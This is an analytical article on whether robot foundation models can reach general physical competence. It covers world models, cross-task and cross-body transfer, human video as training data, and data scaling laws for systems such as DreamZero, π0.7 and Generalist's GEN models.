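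Learned models of Minecraft can also produce convincing video that doesn't follow the player's actions. Hafner and colleagues had a person attempt 16 tasks inside several of these models. In Oasis, the player placed a few blocks and the model filled the scene with large structures that nobody had built. The player completed 5 tasks in Oasis and 14 in Dreamer 4, although Dreamer 4's memory covers only 9.6 seconds. A robot that planned with a model like Oasis might predict that one push would load the whole dishwasher.

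### Compounding error

To look further ahead, a planner has to feed the model's predictions back into it. If each predicted step is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that every step is right is about 90% for ten steps and about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) for 100 steps. At V-JEPA 2's four steps per second, 100 steps cover only 25 seconds.

In practice, prediction errors are rarely independent. Once a model predicts the wrong position for a plate, its next prediction starts from that position and may involve a situation unlike any in its training data. Some physical processes reduce errors instead, as when a plate enters a slot slightly off-centre and still settles at the bottom.

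Replanning helps because a real observation replaces the predicted state after each action. A 100-step job then requires 100 short predictions, each starting from what the robot has just observed. With the same numbers, about one of those predictions will still be wrong, but the robot can see the result and adjust if the mistake is reversible, which dropping a glass is not. Replanning also doesn't fix a consistent error, so an arm whose model always underestimates how slippery wet plates are will keep dropping them.

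Frequent replanning doesn't help a planner that looks only a few steps ahead when the right first step seems to lead away from the goal. To put a plate behind a bowl, the arm may have to move the bowl out of the way first, which can make the scene look less like the goal picture. A planner that looked further ahead could find that this move is worthwhile, but its prediction errors would compound again and it would have far more sequences to search. With ten possible actions at each step, there are ten billion sequences of ten steps. V-JEPA 2 avoided this longer search by using the intermediate pictures.

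Training can also reduce compounding prediction error. Dreamer 4 adds slight noise to past frames so that the model becomes robust to its own small errors, and a value function estimates the rewards beyond the imagined sequence. Zidan and colleagues still list compounding error among the field's persistent challenges.

### World action models

A world action model predicts the robot's next observations and actions together, and Zhu explains how one network could do this. The joint distribution of actions and future observations contains a policy (the action, given the situation), a forward model (the result, given the action) and an inverse model (the action that would explain a change).

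Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, built such a model, DreamZero, at NVIDIA. They write its prediction as

p(video, actions | history, instruction) = p(video | history, instruction) × p(actions | history, video).

DreamZero predicts a video of the robot carrying out the instruction and finds movements that match the video. A single network with 14 billion parameters, already trained to generate video, produces both at once. Training minimises one squared error for removing noise from the video and the actions. Unlike V-JEPA 2, DreamZero does not compare candidate actions and pick the one with the best predicted result.

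The robot carries out up to 1.6 seconds of movement at a time while the network computes what comes next. After each stretch, real camera frames replace the predicted ones in the network's memory, which stops errors in the video from accumulating. The first version took 5.7 seconds to generate each stretch, which was too slow for a robot that has to react to its surroundings. The team reduced this to about 0.15 seconds.

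Ye and colleagues compared DreamZero with vision-language-action models that don't predict video. Those models had already trained on thousands of hours of robot recordings, and all the systems then trained on the same 500 hours from a two-armed robot. The tests used unfamiliar rooms and objects and gave partial credit for unfinished tasks. On tasks included in the training, DreamZero made 62.2% of the possible progress on average, compared with 27.4% for the best competitor. On ten new tasks, including ironing and untying shoelaces, DreamZero averaged 39.5% and the best competitor 16.3%. Each system made 80 attempts at each of the two groups of tasks.

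These are large differences, but the developers ran the tests themselves, and partial progress is less useful than a finished job. In a separate test of 20 unfamiliar tasks on a single-armed robot, DreamZero completed nine of 40 attempts (22.5%), while two competitors completed five and three of 40. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of prediction, because DreamZero started from a network trained on web video, while its competitors started from networks trained on still images and text. When the team trained the systems further on particular jobs, DreamZero did much better than its competitors at packing fruit but only about as well as the best of them at folding shirts and clearing tables.

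Most of DreamZero's failures began with errors in its predicted video, which the robot then followed accurately. Ye and colleagues conclude that better video models would directly produce better robots.

### Prediction during training or during work

A robot may benefit from learning to predict even if it makes no predictions while it works. *Fast-WAM* (2026) tested this with a model that learns to predict video during training but skips the prediction when it controls a robot. The model performed competitively with leading methods in simulation and on real robots. In the controlled comparisons, as summarised in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026), removing video prediction from training reduced performance more than skipping it at run time.

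*iWAM* (2026) describes an intermediate design, in which the video network runs once and passes its internal activity to the policy without finishing a predicted video. DreamZero's fastest version similarly learns to choose actions while the predicted video is still mostly noise, and Ye and colleagues report little loss of performance.

Some evidence also supports using predicted futures at run time. *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (2026) cites work on a system called Faster-WAM, which found that this is important for coping with changes in the surroundings. The dispute is therefore least settled for unfamiliar conditions, which matter most for claim 2. If prediction helps mainly during training, tasks would share a better way of representing scenes, and the robot would not need to consult a simulator. Whether every generally capable agent must contain a world model is a separate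 theoretical question.

### What "shared" can mean

In the strongest sense, a shared model is one set of weights that serves every task. Dreamer 4's network handles 20 Minecraft tasks, with an input that specifies the current one. The forum commenter's shared software components would also work this way. When tasks share weights, learning one can immediately improve or worsen performance on another.

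Robots can also share a representation while keeping separate policies. V-JEPA 2's frozen encoder supplies features to both the robot predictor and separate networks that classify actions in videos. Because the encoder is frozen, training one of these networks can't harm the others, but it can't improve the encoder either. Any detail the encoder leaves out, such as a hairline crack in a glass, is unavailable to every network that relies on the encoder.

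The weakest form of sharing between world models is training on pooled data. V-JEPA 2's predictor, the adapted Cosmos and one version of DreamZero all learned from DROID, a public collection of robot recordings, but they are separate networks, so improving one does not improve the others unless someone retrains them. DreamZero is not a single model for all robots either, because Ye and colleagues pretrained it separately for each of two robot bodies. Whether pooling data across bodies helps is a separate question.

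*Toward Unified Robot Learning* (Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues, 2026) finds that many robot systems still treat perception, action and prediction as separate components. Claim 2 requires at least a shared representation. With pooled data alone, each robot would have its own model, and the robots would share only recordings.

### Accurate prediction without the underlying mechanics

A shared model helps with a new task only if it has learned something the new task needs. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with planets, whose motion follows a known law. The researchers trained a 109-million-parameter network on 10 million simulated solar systems, each written as a sequence of positions. The network predicted the next positions in unseen systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 means no error).

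The team then used what it calls an inductive bias probe. Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to generalise from a few examples in one way rather than another. The researchers made 100 small datasets in which the answer was a simple function of the true state, meaning the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They fine-tuned the network on each dataset and looked at its answers for new cases. A network that had organised its knowledge around the true state should give similar answers for similar states, but this one often gave different answers for similar states and similar answers for very different ones.

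They also fine-tuned the network to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. A program then searched for the formula that best fit the network's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). When the researchers applied the same procedure to a learner that was given the true state, it recovered the correct law every time.

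Part of this test may be unfairly hard. A planet's path around a much heavier sun barely depends on the planet's own mass, so a record of positions contains little information about m₁. But three of the five formulas left out distance, which the positions do show.

The researchers found a similar pattern in the board game Othello, where networks trained on lists of moves predicted a legal next move at least about 90% of the time. A network fine-tuned to reconstruct the board often put pieces in the wrong places, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The network had kept the information needed to predict legal moves and lost some of the rest. Among the five types of network tested, those with better probe scores also did better at new tasks that depended on the board, such as judging which colour had more pieces.

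A robot's world model could have the same weakness. It might predict how plates slide from their shape and speed, without separating the effect of weight from that of friction. That could be enough to load a dishwasher, but a robot stacking plates on a shelf may need an estimate of their weight to avoid overloading it. A very low prediction error on dishwashing videos would not reveal the problem.

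Vafa and colleagues did not test learning from a robot's own experiments, since a network trained only on observations of planets cannot run any. But including actions in the data isn't enough, because the Othello records consisted entirely of players' moves. Good predictions on familiar tasks are therefore weak evidence for claim 2. DreamZero's progress on tasks absent from its training is more direct evidence.

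## Whether skill at one task or on one robot body carries over to others

The transfer from task A to task B is how well a robot does B after training on both tasks, minus how well it does B after training on B alone:

T(A→B) = P_B(A and B) − P_B(B alone).

Suppose a robot trained only on recordings of shelf stacking succeeds in 60% of attempts. If adding recordings of dishwasher loading raises this to 72%, the transfer is +12 percentage points. If adding the same dishwasher data lowers an egg-packing robot's success rate from 80% to 71%, the transfer is −9 points. Wet plates need a tight grip, and a network that shares its weights between the two jobs may have started to grip the eggs too tightly.

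Small samples make such differences hard to measure. With 20 attempts in each condition, the gain of 12 points has a standard error of about 15 points, so the true effect could easily be zero. Researchers can also measure transfer by how much data it saves. On three tasks in *DexRoam* (2026), training on 25 robot demonstrations combined with recordings of people worked at least as well as training on 50 robot demonstrations alone.

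A robot's skill may have to carry over to a new object, place, task or body. New crockery or a new kitchen mostly tests whether the robot copes with unfamiliar sights, and success only broadens one skill. A new task changes the goal and the order of the steps but not the physics. A new body changes the effects of the robot's actions, because turning the elbow joint by ten degrees moves the end of a longer arm further. Claim 2 depends mainly on transfer across tasks and bodies.

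In 2022, DeepMind trained one network, Gato, on data from 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images and stacking blocks with a real arm. It reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of them, which is evidence that one network can learn many skills, but not that the skills help one another. In 2023, the Open X-Embodiment collaboration pooled over a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. Where a laboratory had little data of its own, a model trained on the pooled data succeeded about 50% more often than the laboratory's original method. Where a laboratory had plenty of data, the same model did no better than one trained on that robot's data alone, although a much larger model did.

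### From human video to robots

Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested transfer between the very different bodies of humans and robots. People wore cameras on their heads and wrists and repeated household tasks while software tracked their hands in three dimensions. The researchers treated each person as one more robot, converting the motion of the palm and two fingers into the kind of movement target a gripper receives. They then fine-tuned Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model on this data without any special step to match human images to robot images. Because it is hard to estimate how far open a hand is, the model used only robot data to learn when to close the gripper.

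Each of the four tests included something that appeared only in the human recordings, which totaled 14 hours. Fine-tuning used an equal mix of these recordings and robot data from the most similar task. The comparison model trained on the robot data alone.

| Task | Shown only in human video | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | The kitchen | 32% | 71% |
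| Tidying a dresser | The bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | Some of the objects | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs by colour | The sorting rule | 57% | 78% |

The first two rows give success rates, the third a score for items placed in the correct bin, and the fourth sorting accuracy. Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025) describes the improvement as roughly twofold. That is accurate for the spice rack and the dresser, but clearing a table improved by only 10 points, and each experiment had just 20 to 40 trials.

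Some of this learning may be limited. In the egg test, the robot could already pick up eggs and put them in cartons, so the human video only had to teach it which carton to choose. The robot had to learn more for the tidying tasks, where one part of the system chose the next step in words and another produced the movements. The full gain appeared only when both parts had learned from the human video. When only the first part had, the robot sometimes responded to "pick up the spice bottle" by grabbing a bottle that was already on the tray. However, the comparison model had never seen the test kitchen or bedroom, so some of the gain may have come from familiarity with the room.

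Kareer and colleagues then varied the pretraining that came before the human video. One network had no robot pretraining, and others were pretrained on 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the available variety of scenes and tasks on the target robots. A final version added data from other kinds of robot. Human video gave no benefit at 0% or 25%, a large benefit at 75% and 100%, and an even larger one when data from other robots was included. On the dresser task, it gave no benefit up to the 50% level and may have made performance worse. On the egg task, more varied pretraining soon stopped helping the model trained only on robot data, but it kept helping the model that also had human video.

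This is better evidence for claim 2 than any of the individual gains, because experience on other tasks and robots determined how much the model could learn from people. In a two-dimensional plot of the network's internal features, human and robot examples formed separate groups when pretraining was narrow and overlapped more as it became broader. A shared representation would explain this, but the plot doesn't establish that the overlap caused the gain. The amount of robot data grew with its variety, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of the two.

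### One model for many tasks and robots

Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) tested variety more directly in *π0.7*. They trained one model without the 20% of their robot data that had the most diverse tasks, and another without a random 20%. Although both models had the same amount of data, the first did substantially worse on short tasks that neither had practised. A thousand hours of mixed chores should therefore prepare a robot for a new chore better than a thousand hours of folding shirts.

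π0.7 is a vision-language-action model with about 5 billion parameters. Some 4 billion belong to Gemma 3 and 860 million to a smaller network that generates movements. The training mixture includes demonstrations on many kinds of robot, attempts by earlier models, operators' corrections, public robot datasets, first-person video of people, and images and text from the web.

Much of this data shows the robot doing badly, so every recording can be labelled with its speed, its quality from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. This extends the positive and negative labels that Physical Intelligence used in Recap. When the robot works, it is told to move fast, with top quality and no mistakes. In a test with T-shirts and shorts, adding lower-quality demonstrations could make a model trained without labels worse, but a model trained with labels kept improving. The test involved only one task, but it suggests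 a way to limit negative transfer, since a network that can distinguish its sources doesn't have to average conflicting behaviour.

The labels also allowed one model to learn from earlier specialist models. Without further training on individual tasks, π0.7 matched the success of the separate Recap models at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes, and it was faster at the harder laundry task and the boxes. Its training data included the specialists' attempts, so this is evidence that one network can hold all their skills, but not that it could have learned them without specialised practice.

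The test of transfer between bodies used a pair of UR5e arms, which are longer and heavier than the robots that supplied the laundry data. None of the training data showed UR5e arms folding laundry, yet π0.7 used them to fold a T-shirt successfully 80% of the time. Ten experienced operators, who had also never folded shirts with these arms, succeeded 80.6% of the time by remote control. On average, π0.7 completed 85.6% of the task and the operators completed 90.9%. Operators of the smaller robot often tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, whereas π0.7 grasped the cloth from directly above, which suited the larger arms.

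Two details make this result less dramatic than it sounds. The operators had no warm-up and were using arms that are awkward to control remotely, so the robot matched people folding under those conditions, not people folding by hand. The UR5e also appeared elsewhere in the training data doing other jobs, so only its pairing with this task was new.

Ai and colleagues report success rates of about 60–80% on unseen tasks and unseen combinations of task and robot, and often above 90% on familiar tasks. The unseen tasks included pressing the plunger on a French press, scooping rice into a cooker and wiping headphones with a cloth. This is progress towards claim 3, but the developers chose the tasks, and all of them resemble kitchen or office activities, which are only a small part of physical work.

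It is also unclear how much of the success came from prediction, which claim 2 requires. Before some movements, a second network generates pictures of how the scene should look at the end of the current step. The developers call this network a world model, although it predicts from a written instruction rather than a planned movement. The pictures helped considerably with folding on the UR5e and were critical when the robot had to move food from the microwave to the fridge, the reverse of what it had practised. They made little difference on the short new tasks. Shared weights clearly carried skill between tasks, but only some of that transfer depended on prediction.

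### The air fryer

In the best-known example, a robot had to put a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task for which Physical Intelligence had collected no demonstrations. According to the company's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), the robot made a reasonable attempt when told only to load the potato, but didn't finish. It did much better when a person coached it through steps such as "open the air fryer".

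The team then used the coaching sessions to train a policy that produces the step-by-step instructions itself. Across five new tasks, including the air fryer, robots using this policy performed about as well as robots with a live coach. Nobody had to steer the arm or record new movements. The newsletter Savvymonk reports that half an hour of rewording the instructions raised success with the air fryer from about 5% to 95%, but neither the paper nor the company's announcement gives these figures, so they are weak evidence.

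The robot could already make many of the movements the new task required, and the coach supplied the order in which to use them. For a household, a few spoken lessons would be far more convenient than hundreds of demonstrations. But a robot that needs a lesson for each unfamiliar appliance still falls short of claim 3, especially if the owner has to work out every step.

After a long search of the training data, the developers found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer in a home, along with related data from the public DROID collection. They say these look quite different from what π0.7 did. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* objects that the DROID video is very close to loading a potato, since it shows an arm opening an air fryer drawer and placing a bottle inside.

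There are three possible explanations for the robot's success:

- The robot may have recombined skills from other jobs, such as pulling out drawers, picking up vegetables and putting things in containers. If so, removing every air-fryer recording from the training data should do little harm, while removing the drawer recordings should do much more.
- It may have used knowledge from the web. Gemma 3 and the network that generates the pictures learned from huge collections of images before their robot training, and could have known what an air fryer looks like and which part slides out. A version that had never seen images of air fryers should then struggle even with the same robot data.
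- It may have adapted a near-duplicate, meaning a training example so similar that the robot only had to replace the bottle with a potato and adjust for a different arm. In that case, removing the DROID video should cause a large drop.

These explanations can all be partly true. The experiment that removed the most varied data supports recombination for short tasks in general, but it doesn't show what happened with the air fryer. The fridge test, in which pictures from a web-trained network made the difference, gives some support to the web explanation. Physical Intelligence excluded the robot's own attempts at the test tasks from its training data, which rules out one kind of duplicate but not the DROID video. Lucy Shi, a developer, acknowledged that it is very hard to trace where the knowledge came from, according to BusinessGhana.

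Ai and colleagues accept that the model may be remixing familiar behaviour, but argue that this is what compositional generalisation means and that the practical result is similar either way. Their argument is reasonable if all that matters is whether the potato gets cooked. It is less convincing as a defence of claim 3, because recombined skills could extend to jobs that nobody has recorded, while near-duplicates would help only where someone had already recorded nearly the same job. Such recordings are common for kitchen appliances but may not exist for repairing a boiler.

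### Can other data replace robot data?

If variety matters this much, developers need a lot of varied data, but they disagree about whether most of it has to come from robots. In his essay *Sporks of AGI*, Levine argues that simulation, human video and hand-held grippers can supplement real robot data but cannot replace it. A person operates a hand-held gripper like tongs while a camera records the movement, so no robot is needed.

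For each of the three substitutes, engineers must decide how it corresponds to the robot, for example which hand movement counts as closing a gripper. The model can learn usefully only from behaviour that works both in the substitute setting and on the robot. Levine argues that a more capable model gets better at telling the two settings apart, so it carries less over from one to the other. Engineers can hide the difference, perhaps by masking the human hand in the video, but this also removes information the model could have used.

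In *World Models and the Data Problem in Robotics*, Jang (2026), an NVIDIA researcher who worked on DreamZero, argues that human experience is the only large enough source of training data. He points out that collecting data by remote control requires a robot, a skilled operator and a physical space for every hour recorded, and captures only situations that someone chose to set up. Eight billion people, meanwhile, handle objects all day in every kind of place. He proposes training a world model on 100 million hours of first-person video, or about 150 human lifetimes, and then using a few hours of a robot's own play to connect the model's predictions to the robot's motors.

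As evidence, Jang reports that 10 to 20 minutes of video from people or another robot, with no record of the actions, improved DreamZero's performance by over 42% in relative terms, and that 30 minutes of play data was enough to adapt it to a new robot. He acknowledges that DreamZero often attempts the right motion without completing it reliably, that video doesn't record force or touch, and that robots with more joints may need more play data.

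Levine and Jang both have a professional interest in the answer, and they disagree less than their slogans suggest. Levine co-authored the study in which human video improved robots' performance, and Jang expects every robot to need some data of its own. They disagree about how much robot data a new skill will require once human video is plentiful.

Recent experiments support each view on different tasks. In *HumanEgo* (2026), a policy trained on 30 minutes of human video served bread successfully 95% of the time, while the same kind of policy trained on 30 minutes of robot data reached 65%. Jang would predict this sort of result, although it comes from a single task. But on DexRoam's more complicated tasks, which required moving around and using two hands, policies trained without robot demonstrations never succeeded, however the team used the human data.

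*EgoHumanoid-V2* (2026) falls between these results. Using 200 human demonstrations gave a score of 53% on both closing a laptop and pulling a curtain, compared with 63% and 57% using 50 robot demonstrations. For the curtain task, the 200 human demonstrations took about 27% less labour to collect than the 50 robot ones. Human video can therefore be a better use of labour even if an hour of it is less informative than an hour of robot data.

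More robot data can also stop helping when it adds little variety. In *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), increasing robot data from 8,475 to 14,618 hours left success under varied conditions at about 71%. Adding almost 46,000 hours of human video to the larger set raised it to 74.4%. The gain is small for so much video, but it supports Jang's claim that people can provide variety that remote-controlled robots lack. The model still had all 14,618 hours of robot data, so the result doesn't show that human video could have replaced that data.

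The strongest evidence for Levine comes from experiments that measure which movements improve. In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept the robot data fixed and increased the human data a hundredfold, to more than 1,800 hours. On a real two-armed robot, errors in predicting where the wrist would move fell by about 19–20%, but predictions of wrist rotation and finger position did not improve consistently. Success in simulated kitchen tasks rose by only about 6 percentage points, to around 45%. If more human video continues to help robots reach for things but not handle them, robot data will remain essential for work that depends on precise contact.

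Yuan and colleagues suggest that inaccurate hand tracking may be partly responsible, so better recordings could help. Their results complicate both Jang's and Levine's arguments. The vision-language-action model, which maps images directly to movements, gained more from additional human video than the world action model did, although Jang expects models of its kind to reach a dead end. As the human data increased, it also represented people and robots more similarly, the opposite of the growing separation Levine fears. However, these models learned from tracked hand movements, and Jang is mainly interested in the far larger supply of video without such tracking.

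Jang's position would gain support if, as the supply of human video grew, each new skill still needed no more than a few hours of robot data, even for delicate work. Levine's would gain support if the amount needed rose with every new kind of contact, or if human video stopped helping well before the robot became reliable. One of Jang's own examples would make a good test. A person picks up a credit card from a table by sliding a fingertip under it, but a two-finger gripper has to push the card over the edge first. Jang's case would be much stronger if a robot that had learned mainly from human video found this second method after a little general play. Levine's case would be much stronger if the robot needed demonstrations with the gripper, and new ones for coins, keys and sheets of paper.

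## Whether more robot data brings predictable gains

Claim 3 is that enough shared skill becomes general physical competence. No robot has that competence yet, so the case for it rests largely on trends. If each increase in training data reduces a robot's errors by a predictable amount, developers can estimate how much data a given level of skill will require. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates error to model size or to the amount of data or computation.

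### The formula and what it implies

Generalist, a company that trains models for many kinds of robot, published such a formula in November 2025. According to Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, the error on a given set of tasks follows

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α.

D is the size of the pretraining dataset, counted in action trajectories, which are recorded stretches of movement. L(D) is the error after the model has also trained on a fixed amount of data from the tasks in question. Generalist measures this error by comparing the model's predicted next action with the actual next action in a recording not used for training. D_c is a fitted constant, equal to the dataset size at which the formula gives an error of 1. The exponent α, also fitted, sets how quickly the error falls as D grows.

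The text of the announcement gives no value for α, so suppose it is 0.3. Doubling the data would then cut the error by about 19% (2^−0.3 ≈ 0.81). Halving the error would take about ten times the data (2^(1/0.3) ≈ 10), and halving it again would take another tenfold increase. Generalist had 270,000 hours of recordings and was adding about 10,000 a week. At that rate, it would double its data in about six months but need nearly five years to reach ten times as much.

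Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, estimated exponents from earlier research. They screened 327 papers and fitted a curve to each experiment that reported success rates at three or more scales. Their formula is similar but predicts the percentage of failed attempts and adds a constant for failures that more data would never remove. Across 131 data-scaling experiments, the average exponent was 0.276.

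The average combines seen and unseen tasks, and the difference between them matters a great deal for claim 3 because general physical competence is mostly the ability to do unseen tasks. On tasks the robots had seen in training, the mean exponent was 0.389, so halving the removable failures would take about six times the data. On unseen tasks it was 0.155, and the same reduction would take nearly 90 times the data.

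These estimates are rough because they rest on 15 experiments with seen tasks and 27 with unseen ones, the tasks differed, and the typical experiment covered only a tenfold range of data. When Sartor and Thompson dropped the curves that fitted poorly, the exponent for unseen tasks rose to 0.215, which implies about 25 times the data. All of this work predates published results from hundreds of thousands of hours of data.

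### GEN-0: bigger models and more data

People recorded most of this "robot data" with handheld or wearable grippers in homes, warehouses and workplaces. Generalist later said that the pretraining data for GEN-0 and its successor GEN-1 included no data from robots. In Levine's terms, these recordings are a substitute for robot data.

Generalist ran two main experiments with GEN-0. In the first, it trained models of different sizes and tracked their error on a long task completely withheld from training. The model with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. The company calls this stall ossification. Researchers had seen it in language models about a hundredth the size of the stalled model, and Generalist suggests that physical skill may need a larger network before extra data helps.

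In the second, the company pretrained models on different fractions of the data and then trained each on 16 sets of tasks, including building with Lego, packing fast food and handling clothes. More pretraining data lowered the error on all 16. The company fitted its power law to these results and used it to estimate the error on clothes handling after a billion trajectories.

Generalist also tested the models on real robots, after training them on only 5.6 hours of data from each test task. Evaluators did not know which model they were watching, and models with more pretraining completed more attempts. The best results, up to 99%, came from combining all the pretraining data with more than 550 hours from the task itself. Different people collected the pretraining and task data in different places, which makes it less likely that the robots were repeating something they had already seen.

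### What "99% reliability" meant for GEN-1

In April 2026, Generalist announced GEN-1, pretrained on more than half a million hours of recordings. With about one hour of robot data per task, it reached an average success rate of 99%. The company gave comparisons for three tasks:

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding a box | 13% | 81% | 99% |
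| Packing a phone | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The averages Generalist quotes for the two weaker versions, 19% and 64%, exactly match the averages of these three rows. The 99% is therefore the chance that a robot completes one more repetition of a short job it has trained for, not a job picked at random. Generalist says that some tasks it tried did not reach 99%, and that others would need a higher rate before the robot was useful.

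GEN-1 folded 86 T-shirts in a row, serviced robot vacuums more than 200 times and packed blocks more than 1,800 times without help. It also folded a box in about 12 seconds, nearly three times as fast as earlier models.

Extra data probably explains only part of the improvement from GEN-0 to GEN-1. GEN-1 had roughly twice as much pretraining data. If failures followed a power law with an exponent of 0.3, doubling the data would have cut them from 36% to about 29%. Getting from 36% to 1% through data alone would require an exponent above 5, whereas 87% of the experiments that Sartor and Thompson reviewed had exponents between 0 and 1. Failures could fall faster than the error in predicted movements, but Generalist also credits better algorithms, reinforcement learning, human guidance and changes in how the model runs.

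This fits what Dong and colleagues found about short periods of practice. Pretraining seems to give a robot a good start on many jobs, and practice then makes it reliable at one of them. The practice step is evidence for claim 1. If every job needs its own practice, a company could produce a long list of 99% results without coming much closer to claim 3.

### Learning from one demonstration: GEN-1.5

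GEN-1.5, released in August 2026, bears more directly on claim 3 because it needs so little new training. The model can take in the last 30 seconds of video, movement and other sensor data. A person performs a task once with a pair of handheld grippers, which takes 3 to 12 seconds, and the recording is fed into that 30-second window. The robot then attempts the task from a different starting position, without any change to the network. GEN-1.5 needs a demonstration of the movement instead of the verbal coaching that π0.7 needed to load an air fryer.

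Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports an average success rate of 59% across ten tasks, such as opening jars, working zippers and taking money out of a wallet. In a second test, the company trained the network on five minutes of data per task, or about 50 demonstrations. Ten updates changed the weights by less than 0.15% and raised the average to 83%.

The most striking example began with demonstrations of a brush sweeping a block into a bowl. When the developers gave the robot a banana, it used the banana as a brush, and when they gave it a dustpan, it lifted the block with the pan and tipped it into the bowl. Generalist searched nearly 1.9 million scenes in its pretraining data and found nothing that closely resembled this. If the search was thorough, the robot was doing more than adapting a near-duplicate from its training data, which was hard to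 rule out in π0.7's air fryer example.

Even so, these tasks are single steps. If a household job took ten such steps, each with an independent 83% chance of success, the robot would finish without a mistake about 16% of the time. At 59% per step, it would do so about once in 200 attempts. Recovering from mistakes would let it finish more often, and GEN-1.5 does sometimes recover.

Generalist describes learning from a short demonstration as "reminding the model of something it nearly knows". Li (2026), in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, similarly argues that a few seconds of demonstration can't teach a robot how to grasp or control objects, and can only show it what to do now. If so, the range of tasks GEN-1.5 can learn this way depends on how broad its pretraining was. It might immediately learn to handle a new kind of jar but fail to learn to use a plastering trowel.

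### How much outside evidence there is

All of these figures come from Generalist. Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) attributes the GEN-1 results to the company, and Humanoid.guide's *Generalist unveils GEN-1.5 for one shot physical learning* notes that the GEN-1.5 announcement included no independent validation. No outside group appears to have published a test of any of the three models.

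Li reports that Ted Xiao, who worked on Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, called learning from a single demonstration a "holy grail" of the field and GEN-1.5 the best result so far. Radical Ventures, an investor in Generalist, calls it the first company to demonstrate clear scaling laws in robotics. That claim is at least debatable, since Sartor and Thompson had already fitted power laws to dozens of robot experiments, although each used far less data.

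The best outside evidence comes from *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), which describes a vision-language-action model that Xiaomi pretrained on over 100,000 hours of recordings from handheld grippers. For its scaling experiments, the team took about 20,000 of those hours and pretrained copies of the model on an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of them. It then gave each copy the same further training on robots and tested it on four household tasks. The copies had been trained on these tasks, but not in the test rooms or with the particular objects used.

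With no pretraining on movement, the robots succeeded 26% of the time. With an eighth of the data they succeeded 53% of the time, and with all of it 75%. The last doubling of the data added 6 percentage points. Failures fell from 47% to 25% as the data grew eightfold, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.3. This estimate rests on very few points, but it suggests that the earlier hypothetical case was realistic.

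If the same curve continued, the full 100,000 hours would give a success rate of about 85%. Reaching 99% would take about 800 million hours. Developers are unlikely to collect that much data for tidying sofas, so they would have to rely on better training methods or on practice, as Generalist did.

Xiaomi also tested its model on RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks. The developers report a success rate of 57.6% in their introduction but 57.4% in their results. The success rates for the three groups of tasks average 57.4%. The previous best was 46.6%.

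| Type of task | Previous overall leader | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Single skills | 79.4% | 80.2% |
| Combinations seen in training | 48.3% | 57.1% |
| New combinations | 7.9% | 32.1% |

The last row is more informative than the overall gain of about 11 points, because claim 3 requires robots to recombine familiar skills. The new model did this four times as often as the previous leader, though another earlier model had managed 14.9%. The new model still failed at two-thirds of these tasks, all of which take place in kitchens. On RoboDojo, another simulated benchmark, it completed only 3.6% of tasks with open-ended instructions, the best result of any model tested. These comparisons also don't isolate the effect of data, because the competing models differ in design.

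### Lower error without more finished tasks

The power law for GEN-0 predicts error in the next action, but a customer cares whether the robot packs the box. Real-robot tests by Generalist and Xiaomi show that the two usually improve together. However, one can improve without the other, for at least three reasons.

Most moments in a task are easy, so a model's average error can fall even as it gets worse at the hard ones. Suppose the kitchen arm spends 95% of its time moving through empty air and 5% gripping plates. One model has an average error of 1.0 in the air and 2.0 while gripping, which gives 1.05 overall. A second has errors of 0.8 and 3.0, which gives 0.91 overall, but it will drop more plates because it grips less accurately.

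There is often more than one correct action. Suppose a bowl is in the gripper's way, and demonstrators pass 5 cm to the left of it half the time and 5 cm to the right the other half. A model that always goes right has a squared error of 0 in half the recordings and 100 in the rest, for an average of 50. A model that predicts the midpoint has a lower squared error, 25 every time, but hits the bowl. Partly for this reason, Generalist uses a second measure. It found that models with a high prediction error can still be good starting points for reinforcement learning if their varied actions stay close to what people do.

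Finally, the recordings contain only situations that people got into. A robot's own small mistakes soon take it into other situations, and a low error on the recordings doesn't show what it will do there.

In Xiaomi's experiments, differences in prediction error somewhat understated the benefit of a larger model. Models with about 2, 5 and 10 billion parameters differed less in prediction error than models trained on different amounts of data did, but their success rates on real robots were 61%, 75% and 79%.

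### A smooth curve and a new kind of ability

Even if error perfectly predicted success, the formula would not forecast general competence, because D_c and α describe one set of tasks. To draw the curve for clothes handling, Generalist had to train and test models on clothes handling. The formula has no term for how different a new task is, so it can't predict how well the same model would plaster a wall or find a leak under a sink. To predict plastering performance, someone would have to collect plastering data and fit a new curve.

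More data of the same kind can also improve a model's average performance without improving its performance on some tasks. If 90% of a test set involves moving rigid objects and 10% involves handling wet cloth, a model could halve its error on the first group and make no progress on the second, and its average error could still fall smoothly as data is added.

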